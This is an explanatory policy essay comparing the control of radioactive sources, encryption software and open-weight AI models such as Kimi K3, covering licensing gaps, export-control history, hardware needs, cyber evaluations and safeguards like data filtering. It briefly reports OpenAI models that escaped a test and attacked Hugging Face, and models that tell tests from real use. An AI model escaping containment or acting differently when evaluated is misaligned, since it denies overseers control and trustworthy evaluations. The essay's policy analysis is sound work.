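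NRC staff drafted a rule that would have made sellers verify category 3 licences. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on the rule and were "unable to reach a decision" (NRC, 2024). In *SECY-22-0112*, Commissioner Wright had voted against the new checks. A two-to-two vote in 2009 had also blocked a proposal to add category 3 sources to the national tracking system, which therefore covers only categories 1 and 2. In March 2026 GAO reported that the NRC had taken no further action on verification. The NRC had also postponed its work on making licences harder to forge, and now expects to finish it in early 2027.

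The two agencies disagree mainly about which harms to count. Both worry about a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The NRC considers immediate deaths and injuries from radiation, and a category 3 source is unlikely to cause many of these. GAO also counts the evacuation and the clean-up, and estimates that a category 3 bomb could lead to hundreds of deaths during evacuation and cost billions of dollars. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, in which about one curie of caesium-137, less than a category 3 quantity, led to $156 million in clean-up and other costs.

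GAO has the better case on verification, because contamination would be costly even if nobody died of radiation, and making a phone call is little work for a seller. However, GAO's estimate of deaths depends heavily on how people behave in an evacuation, and no terrorist has yet detonated a dirty bomb. The NRC told GAO that it could immediately order sellers to make verification calls but saw no sufficient basis for doing so.

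### Looser rules in 2026

The NRC is now relaxing several rules, after an executive order of May 2025 told it to revise its regulations. Since 2013, the NRC's *10 CFR Part 37* has required holders of category 1 and 2 quantities to take security measures, including background checks on staff who can reach the material unaccompanied. In April 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the repeat check every ten years and the weekly confirmation that category 2 material is still in place, and to require coordination with local police every three years instead of annually. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, gives 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

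The NRC reasonably points out that no repeat check has ever led an employer to withdraw someone's access, which suggests that the checks achieve little beyond perhaps deterring a few people. Its argument against weekly confirmation is weaker. It says workers handle many category 2 devices daily and would notice if one disappeared, but that gives little protection to a device in storage, or against the worker who normally handles it.

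A second proposal, from May 2026, would let firms hold portable gauges and some other equipment after registering and paying a fee, without applying for an individual licence. According to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026), a law firm summary, they would have to stay below set quantities and would still face inspections. The fake company of 2007 tried to buy construction-site machines containing americium and caesium, apparently much like these gauges. One such gauge is not very dangerous, so lighter treatment makes sense if somebody adds up each buyer's purchases. But sellers don't have to verify category 3 licences, and the national system does not track category 3 quantities, so a patient buyer has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

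On 5 October 2026 the NRC also published a proposed rule that would let people hold a wider range of small quantities of radioactive material without a licence. It is taking comments until 4 November, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026).

### Central rules with scattered enforcement

The NRC administers only about 10 per cent of the country's more than 18,000 licences for radioactive materials. States issue the rest under agreements with the NRC. Indiana became the 41st such state in September 2026, and the NRC transferred 213 licences to it, according to WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026). The NRC reviews each state's programme before signing an agreement and periodically afterwards. States have three years to issue compatible rules after the NRC adopts a rule they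 must follow, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026).

Dividing enforcement between the NRC and the states leaves practical gaps. In 2022, 30 of the 39 states then in the scheme did not enter their category 3 licences in the NRC's shared database, so a seller could not look up a customer from those states. But GAO's tests give little evidence that the central regulator is more careful. In 2007 the NRC issued a licence without a visit while a state insisted on one, and in the second test a state was careless while an NRC office and another state were not. Having several regulators limits how many licences one careless office can issue. It also gives a dishonest applicant more offices to try, and a licence from the weakest office can be used to buy from sellers across the country. A shared register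 and a duty to consult it would address this without moving all licensing to Washington.

International rules are weaker still. The IAEA's code of conduct on the safety and security of sources, which the United States and other governments endorsed in 2003, is not legally binding. It covers categories 1 to 3, and says states should list at least categories 1 and 2 in a national register. IAEA inspectors check states' accounts of uranium and plutonium, but they have no similar power to count a hospital's caesium. A country with an underfunded regulator can endorse the code and still lose track of its sources.

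### Replacing the source

Governments can avoid much of this trouble by helping holders switch to equipment that has no radioactive source. Blood banks irradiate some blood to disable white cells that could attack a vulnerable patient after a transfusion. Many have used irradiators that contain category 1 or 2 quantities of caesium, as a powdery salt that disperses easily. An X-ray machine does the same job, contains no radioactive material and emits no radiation when it is off. A thief gains nothing useful from it, and regulators need not worry about what happens to a source if the hospital closes.

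In 2018 Congress set a goal of ending the use of caesium blood irradiators in the United States by 31 December 2027. Hospitals take part voluntarily. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, can pay up to half the price of a replacement and the full cost of removing and disposing of the old machine. It had replaced more than a hundred caesium irradiators by the early 2020s. France and Norway had replaced theirs by 2016, so a whole country can make the change.

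X-ray machines need reliable electricity and cooling, and they need more maintenance than caesium irradiators, whose sources emit radiation for decades without power. Removing a caesium source also carries risk. The accident at the University of Washington happened when contractors breached the source of a caesium irradiator they were removing under the federal programme.

Even so, the risk of removing a source ends once it reaches secure storage, while a hospital that keeps its irradiator needs guards, vetted staff and inspections for as long as the caesium is dangerous. According to the trade publication HSToday, GAO has suggested relying more on alternatives to radioactive sources where feasible. But a weld inspector on a remote pipeline may have no power for an X-ray machine, and drilling firms have found some of their sources hard to replace, so regulators will still need to license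 and check these users.

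## Encryption software: export control of something that can be copied

Unlike a radioactive source, a computer program is easy to copy. The United States nevertheless tried for much of the 1990s to control encryption programs with the kind of export licence it used for weapons. It largely gave up in 2000.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the US government put strong encryption on its list of munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. A department official explained the reason in a statement quoted by Judge Fletcher (1999) in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, saying that if encryption products spread, foreign targets could more easily keep information from American intelligence. The rule caused little trouble while governments and armies were almost the only users of encryption, but that changed once ordinary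 people had email and companies began to trade online.

### PGP on disk and on paper

In 1991 a bill in the US Senate included a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should let the government read encrypted messages. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, responded by writing PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email, and released it for free that June. He later told a court, in the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, that he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal, and that he gave PGP away so that it would spread widely.

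Older encryption methods required both parties to share a secret key in advance, which governments sent by courier in satchels handcuffed to the wrist. PGP used two keys. Anyone could encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key could decrypt it, so strangers could write to each other securely.

PGP soon spread around the world, and the US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export. He maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. His lawyer, Dubois, warned supporters that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal (*Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end*).

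By then MIT Press had shown how little the export rules could protect. Officials had let books containing encryption code leave the country freely, so in March 1995 the publisher printed all of PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a $55 book. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, conceded that it was mainly "boring source code". But a scanner could read the typeface, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and use a compiler to turn the source code into object code, the ones and zeros a computer executes. In 1997 volunteers in Europe did this with a later version of PGP.

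MIT Press had asked the State Department to confirm that the book needed no licence, and the department did not reply. Yet when the engineer Phil Karn applied to export a floppy disk containing essentially the same code as a printed book, officials classed the disk as a defence article.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to give people strong encryption while letting the police decrypt their calls. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had designed Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones. Each chip contained its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a warrant could use the serial number to obtain both halves of the permanent key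 and decrypt the conversation.

Clipper thus combined a control on the artefact with central custody of the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around it. The receiving chip checked the transmitted block with a code only 16 bits long, so a forged block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer could try forgeries until one passed, usually in less than an hour. This was too slow for starting a phone call but practical for email, and the police would receive a block they could not use to decrypt the message.

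Engineers could have fixed the flaw by lengthening the code. A more serious problem was that few people outside government bought Clipper phones. Foreigners had no reason to want a telephone whose key the US government held, and outside experts distrusted an encryption method that the government kept secret. Anyone who wanted privacy could use PGP instead. The administration had abandoned the chip by 1996. To make built-in access work, it would have had to suppress the alternatives, which people could copy for free.

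### The rulings on source code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. He thought the distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build encryption from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages, to prove it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, and at first said the same of his academic paper about it, so he sued.

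In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She rejected the government's argument that code loses this protection because it can control a machine.

She objected mainly to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied once they referred a case to the President, and no court could review a refusal. She called the ruling narrow and gave no opinion on object code. In his dissent, Judge Nelson argued that most people who want encryption code want to use it rather than read it, so exporting it is closer to supplying a tool than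 to speaking.

The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the regulations before it could, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The ruling people most often cite for the slogan "code is speech" therefore has no legal force.

Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a second case because he wanted to post encryption code on his website for teaching. Officials had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000, Chief Judge Martin held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh this protection. He sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new regulations, so neither case settled whether the government could have kept its controls.

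### What the controls achieved, and what remains

The regulations of January 2000 let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government, and let companies export most consumer products after a technical review. The lawsuits added to the pressure for change, as did American software companies, which had complained for years that they were losing foreign sales.

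Encryption is still on the US list of dual-use goods. Exporters must classify their products, and some must also submit them for review or report on sales. Exports to embargoed countries and some foreign government customers may need a licence. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify officials only if it uses non-standard cryptography.

The old rules failed to stop individuals from getting PGP, but they gave the government some control over large companies, which were easy to find, had export departments and had much to lose. American firms sold foreigners web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in about eight days using idle computers. The 128-bit keys in the American versions had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values. Millions of people abroad had weaker protection for years because they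 used whatever came with their browser. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

### Why copying defeats a licence

Licensing of physical goods relies on scarcity. A dealer who sells a rifle no longer has it, so he has a reason to demand payment and keep a stock record. Each new criminal needs another rifle, so a rule that stops most diversions prevents most of the harm. Someone who gives away a copy of a program loses nothing, the next copy costs almost nothing, and a single release can supply everyone.

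Suppose 1,000 people lawfully hold an item, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it to a thief in a given year. If the item is a rifle, thieves get one a year on average and the other 999 stay where they are. If it is a secret file, the chance that at least one copy escapes is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

One leak is enough to defeat a licensing system, so a system that works for 99.9 per cent of holders will probably fail within the year. To reduce the risk to 1 per cent, each holder would have to be about a hundred times more careful. With only three holders, each as careless as before, the risk would be 0.3 per cent. Because a file can be copied, it is easier to keep secret with very few holders, and controls on holders are nearly worthless once anyone has published it.

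Encryption software was an especially poor candidate for export control because its methods were in scientific journals, and a competent programmer abroad could write a new program from them without a leaked copy. US rules exempted most other software if it was already available from foreign sources, but not encryption.

### The British order to Apple

Governments that want access to encrypted data now put more pressure on the companies that provide encrypted services. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to make users' encrypted cloud backups accessible, including those of users abroad. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the backup.

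Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop its demand after American objections. But in October, newspapers reported that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. The British government does not confirm or deny such orders.

Britons can still download free encryption software and protect their own backups, as PGP's users protected their email. Most will not bother, so a government can affect far more people by compelling one large company than by trying to suppress a program. But the people the government most wants to watch are the most likely to encrypt their own backups.

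### Whether AI weights must go the same way

Some people conclude from the history of encryption that guarding AI models is futile. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Muffett compares weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with encryption, pirated music and the source code of Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Universities that received the Unix code under strict conditions largely ignored those conditions and passed copies around. By about 1995, Linux, a free replacement, had made the secrecy commercially pointless. Muffett concludes that advice to limit access to weights is sound corporate security but useless for something as large and conceptual as a leading AI model.

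He is right that weights are files and that a published model cannot be recalled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. US regulators implicitly accepted the limits of controlling published models in January 2025, when they introduced an export control on the weights of advanced models but exempted published ones, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. They began to withdraw the rule that May. Authorities also struggle to detect electronic transfers of unpublished weights. They have to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

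But Unix leaked because AT&T gave the code to many universities, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to give customers the weights. Outsiders also can't easily make a substitute. One student could write Snuffle, but training a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and requires specialised chips that few organisations have enough of. Running a large model also takes more hardware than running PGP, though Muffett points out that people have done it on cheap computers.

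These obstacles protect a model only before its release, and even then they weaken as costs fall, so keeping the weights secret probably delays the spread of a capability without preventing it.

Encryption and AI models differ most in the harm that follows when control fails. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it. Zimmermann told the court that human rights groups used PGP to protect witnesses in Guatemala, Burma and the Balkans. Criminals use encryption too, and police have lost evidence to it, but it helps them hide an attack, not carry one out. A sufficiently capable AI model could help someone break into computers or make a weapon. America survived the spread of PGP, but this is poor evidence that it could safely tolerate the spread of every AI model.

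EFF, a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, objected in 2026 to American export controls on two of Anthropic's models, arguing in part that security teams need the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The argument is fair for software security, where attackers and defenders use the same tools. It is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing software.

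### Whether weights are speech

EFF also argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did. Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but even an expert cannot read billions of weights, which people distribute mainly so that computers can run them. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

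An essay on the legal site Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a strong claim to count as pure speech because they model human expression, though it admits that this is contestable. Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, since what a model can produce is separate from what its weights communicate to a reader. But he accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all.

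American courts have not settled when code counts as protected speech. In February 2026 an appeals court ruled on New Jersey's attempt to stop a company from distributing computer files for 3D-printed guns. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, described the question as fresh ground. The court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not shown that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August the company and a gun-rights group, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026), asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. If it is hard to show that gun files are expressive, it will probably be harder to show that model weights are.

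Although it is unclear whether model weights are speech, a government could build free-speech protections into any licensing system for them, as Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Fletcher's objections to the encryption rules suggest that these protections would be clear grounds for refusal, a firm deadline and prompt review by a court. Such a law might well survive a challenge, but it would bind only developers within the government's reach. A foreign company could still publish weights that Americans could download.

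## AI models that anyone can download

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3 model on the website Hugging Face, where people in any country could download them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and was then the largest open-weight model.

Open-weight models fit the premises of the argument for controlling holders very well, but its conclusion is hard to apply to them. The files are useful, easy to move and inert until somebody runs them, and whoever has them can alter them. Once they are published, however, nobody knows who holds them. Anyone with a fast internet connection and a large drive can download Kimi K3. Moonshot released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but the licence sets terms for users, and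 no official vets those users first. The most promising controls therefore act before publication, or on the hardware that people need to run the models.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

The size of a model's files depends on how many weights it has and how precisely the developer stores each one:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 uses a format with 4 bits per weight, according to Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). More than half of the difference comes from an 8-bit scaling number that the format adds for each group of 32 weights, and some parts of the model probably use higher precision. The whole model fits on a 2-terabyte portable drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

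Running the model is much harder than carrying it. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). But different tokens use different parameters, so an operator who wants reasonable speed has to keep all the parameters in the fast memory attached to the chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so an operator needs at least 12 H200s. Many would use 16, since H200s usually come in servers of eight. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, also gave a range of 12 to 16 and put the cost at 100 million to 200 million yen, very roughly $1 million. For a commercial service with many users, Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute.

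| Model | Bits per weight | Size | H200 chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as released | Slightly over 4 | 1,560 GB | 12 |
| Kimi K3 as compressed by volunteers | About 2.5 | About 875 GB | 7 |
| A model with 35 billion parameters | 4 | About 18 GB | 1, or a good gaming card |

Running the model can cost less than buying the chips because people can rent them. If a cloud company charged $3 an hour for each H200, 16 of them would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. Users can also pay another company to run the model for them. Volunteers have made smaller versions, such as *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, though compression on this scale usually reduces quality somewhat. Hobbyists have linked 16 desktop AI machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each, which is enough to hold the whole model, although it would run slowly.

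Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the danger from misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest models need so much hardware and expertise. This is true of someone who wants to run Kimi K3 privately, but less true of someone who can rent chips under a false name. Cloud companies are therefore a useful place to check customers' identities.

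The hardware limit does not apply to smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, has 35 billion parameters and would fit on a gaming graphics card. It cannot do everything that Kimi K3 can, but small models keep improving. If the hardware needed to run a model of a given ability halved every 8.4 months, the pace that Kembery cited for training, a task that takes 12 chips today would take one in about two and a half years. Laws that rely on size can also miss small models. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the European Union presumes a systemic risk only in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that many models people can run at home may fall below this threshold.

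### How far open models lag behind

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the main ones.

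In one test, models tried to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated company network in which a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average it reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven of ten. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the evaluators concluded that Kimi K3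 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

These results don't measure how Kimi K3 would fare against a real company, because nobody was defending the simulated network. They are also imprecise, since one success in ten attempts is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

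The comparison with closed models measures ability fairly, but it is misleading about danger because the evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A criminal has to choose between a stronger closed model, which may refuse his requests and whose developer may be monitoring him, and a weaker open model that he can change as he likes. The open model may already be more useful to him.

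Estimates of the overall lag depend on what researchers measure. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also found that the gap had shrunk in 2026, a finding highlighted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic. On general capability, the research institute Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of six months to a year, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Epoch's more recent estimate is about four months.

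If the lag is five months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January may be available to everyone by June. Companies would then have only about five months to fix the flaws such a model can find. This timeline assumes that someone keeps releasing downloadable models close to the frontier, which became less certain later in 2026.

The lag may be smaller in biology. Zhang reports that when OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. A knowledge test is a poor measure of whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, but these results give little reason to assume that open models are harmless in this field.

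Both attackers and defenders already use open-weight models. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson. In July, Hugging Face had used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

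Anyone who has a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and ordinary customisation sometimes weakens those refusals by accident. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that would still work after a model is downloaded. The best-tested method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, but if filtering has kept that knowledge out, someone who wants to misuse the model would have to teach it.

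In August 2025 researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford reported a direct test of filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents about biological threats. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. They still did badly on these questions after a large amount of further training on the missing subject, and resisted that training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added at the end of training.

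The same researchers found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied with a question, for example from a search engine. Filtering therefore means that people who want to misuse the model must supply more knowledge themselves, which would stop some novices but few experts.

Another approach is modular training, in which the developer trains the model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a separate group of weights, then deletes that group before publishing the rest. The developer can keep the complete model for vetted users. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic tried a version of this on a small model, using ordinary biology in place of dangerous knowledge. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of erasing knowledge from a finished model. In July 2026 Anthropic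 described newer work on modular training, done with the company AE Studio, as promising.

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the filtering experiment, so it is unclear how well either method would work at that scale. Cyber attacks are also a harder subject to remove than biological weapons, because fixing security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. A model that is good at programming in general may also work out what the filter removed.

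Several Chinese developers are nonetheless trying to limit their models' cyber capabilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced those of Hy4 before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing cyber-related material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well but could not eliminate the risk. A model that scores badly on cyber tests at release may still be easy to retrain, so buyers and regulators would also need to see how it performs after retraining.

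### The decision to publish

Few organisations can train a model like Kimi K3, which makes the decision to publish a real chokepoint. It is a fragile one because a single developer can undo the caution of all the others. Suppose that five developers have comparable models and that each is 90 per cent likely to decide against publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

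Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who is unsure whether to publish has a reason to wait, which keeps both options available. Developers usually try to decide by testing the model. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. A company that notices such a mistake can correct it if the model runs only on the company's own servers, but can only warn people if it has published the weights.

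Zhang also notes that British and American officials have recognised restricting publication as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no government has a clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

### Chips as a controlled input

Sastry and colleagues observed that chips are easier to count than files, and the United States has tried to use this by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions matter for open-weight models because Chinese companies now publish many of the best ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, citing Epoch, reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China has about 15 per cent.

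Smugglers have weakened the restrictions. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to run some 300 copies of Kimi K3, though leading American companies train new models on far larger clusters. One criminal case can't show how much smuggling goes undetected. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, but an accusation is weak evidence of where the chips came from.

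People disagree about whether American restrictions on chip exports work. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites DeepSeek R1, a strong model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite the restrictions, as evidence that the restrictions cannot prevent capable models from appearing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that the restrictions also limit dangerous models beyond the reach of American law. Both can be right, because the restrictions have failed to stop China from producing capable models, but with unlimited chips China would probably have produced them sooner and trained larger ones. Chinese companies have also narrowed the gap by training their models on the answers of American models.

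The chip restrictions may have encouraged open release. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes China's approach as partly a product of necessity, because companies short of advanced chips benefit when outside developers improve their models for free. Controlling an input can therefore slow the production of a technology while giving its makers a reason to share it. The restrictions also give Chinese firms a reason to use Chinese chips, and in December 2026 the developer MiniMax launched a flagship model that supports them.

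*The Open Weight Paradox* proposes building controls into the chips themselves. Inspectors could then verify what kind of work a chip was doing, for example, or the chip could limit large unapproved jobs. This would let governments tolerate the wide distribution of weights and supervise their use. The paper acknowledges the difficulties of dealing with older hardware, checking chips on a large scale and protecting civil liberties. Older hardware is a serious problem because millions of chips without such controls are already in use, and gaming cards can run the smaller models. Chip controls are more likely to limit the training of new models, or very large-scale use, than to stop one person with a downloaded copy.

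### Whom withholding delays

Developers often justify keeping weights private as a way to gain time. Commey (2026) objects in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that restriction delays some groups more than others. A foreign intelligence agency may steal a model or obtain a comparable one elsewhere, while a small hospital's security team waits. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives attackers a temporary advantage.

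His model compares four policies for an AI model: keeping it on controlled servers, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. It covers sophisticated attackers and defenders, who can both look for substitutes, and opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get.

Each group finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers find one at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years. Defenders do so at a rate of 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. The benefit that a group gets from immediate publication, measured at a later date, is the value of the model to it multiplied by the chance that it would still have been without a substitute:

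added capability = usefulness × e^(−rate × years)

| Group | Substitutes found per year | Share of the model's usefulness that publication adds after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39 per cent |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50 per cent |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Nearly 100 per cent |

Publication therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunists most. Suppose each unit of capability does as much good when defenders have it as it does harm when either kind of attacker has it. Then publication adds 0.50 units of good and 1.39 of harm. If each unit does only a tenth as much harm when opportunists have it, the harm falls to just under 0.49 and the good very slightly exceeds it, before counting the disadvantage of being unable to undo publication. Whether to publish depends mainly on how much damage unskilled people could do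 with the model, which is one of the things researchers know least about.

Commey finds that each of the four policies is best for some combination of assumptions, and that the results depend strongly on the ranges he allows for them. His model can't settle which policy a developer should choose, but it shows which quantities the developer needs to estimate.

The model assumes that groups find substitutes at independent times, which fits the current situation poorly. When a rival publishes a comparable AI model, every group gets a substitute on the same day, including opportunists. If the average wait for such a release is four months, in line with Epoch's estimate of the lag, the rate is three a year for every group. Publishing now would then add 61 per cent of the AI model's usefulness at two months but only 5 per cent at one year. A single developer's restraint therefore delays access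 by a few months, and restraint by all leading developers could delay it much longer.

Commey also considers whether giving defenders early access would help. It gives them a real head start only if they have put their protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

chance of a head start = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))

Here *d* is the rate at which defenders finish their work, *a* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *w* is the length of the early-access period in years. With six months of early access and the baseline rate for attackers, defenders who need an average of three months succeed 74 per cent of the time, while those who need an average of a year succeed 32 per cent of the time. Early access is therefore more promising for software that a company can update quickly than for hospital equipment or vaccines.

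### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, demand will move to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might not fall by much.

The paper's evidence for this is mostly indirect. It cites chip smuggling, which evades a restriction on hardware, not on weights. It also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People do evade bans on useful technology, but many of those tools run on their developers' servers, so the survey is weak evidence about downloaded models. The paper doesn't estimate how many users would move elsewhere and how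 many would give up. If a restriction stopped 70 out of 100 potential misusers and drove the other 30 out of sight, it might still be worth having.

The paper also points out that customers can retrain hosted models to remove refusals if the developer allows customisation. But the developer can watch for this and close the customer's account.

Its stronger point is that for countries without large data centres, a smaller open-weight model on local servers may be the only AI system they can control. It cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions and 30 of those offer AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how an American export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A country that has downloaded a model does not face that risk, though it may have trouble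 getting newer ones if their makers stop publishing. This is a good reason to keep useful open models available, which can be done without publishing those with the most dangerous abilities.

### The dispute of July 2026

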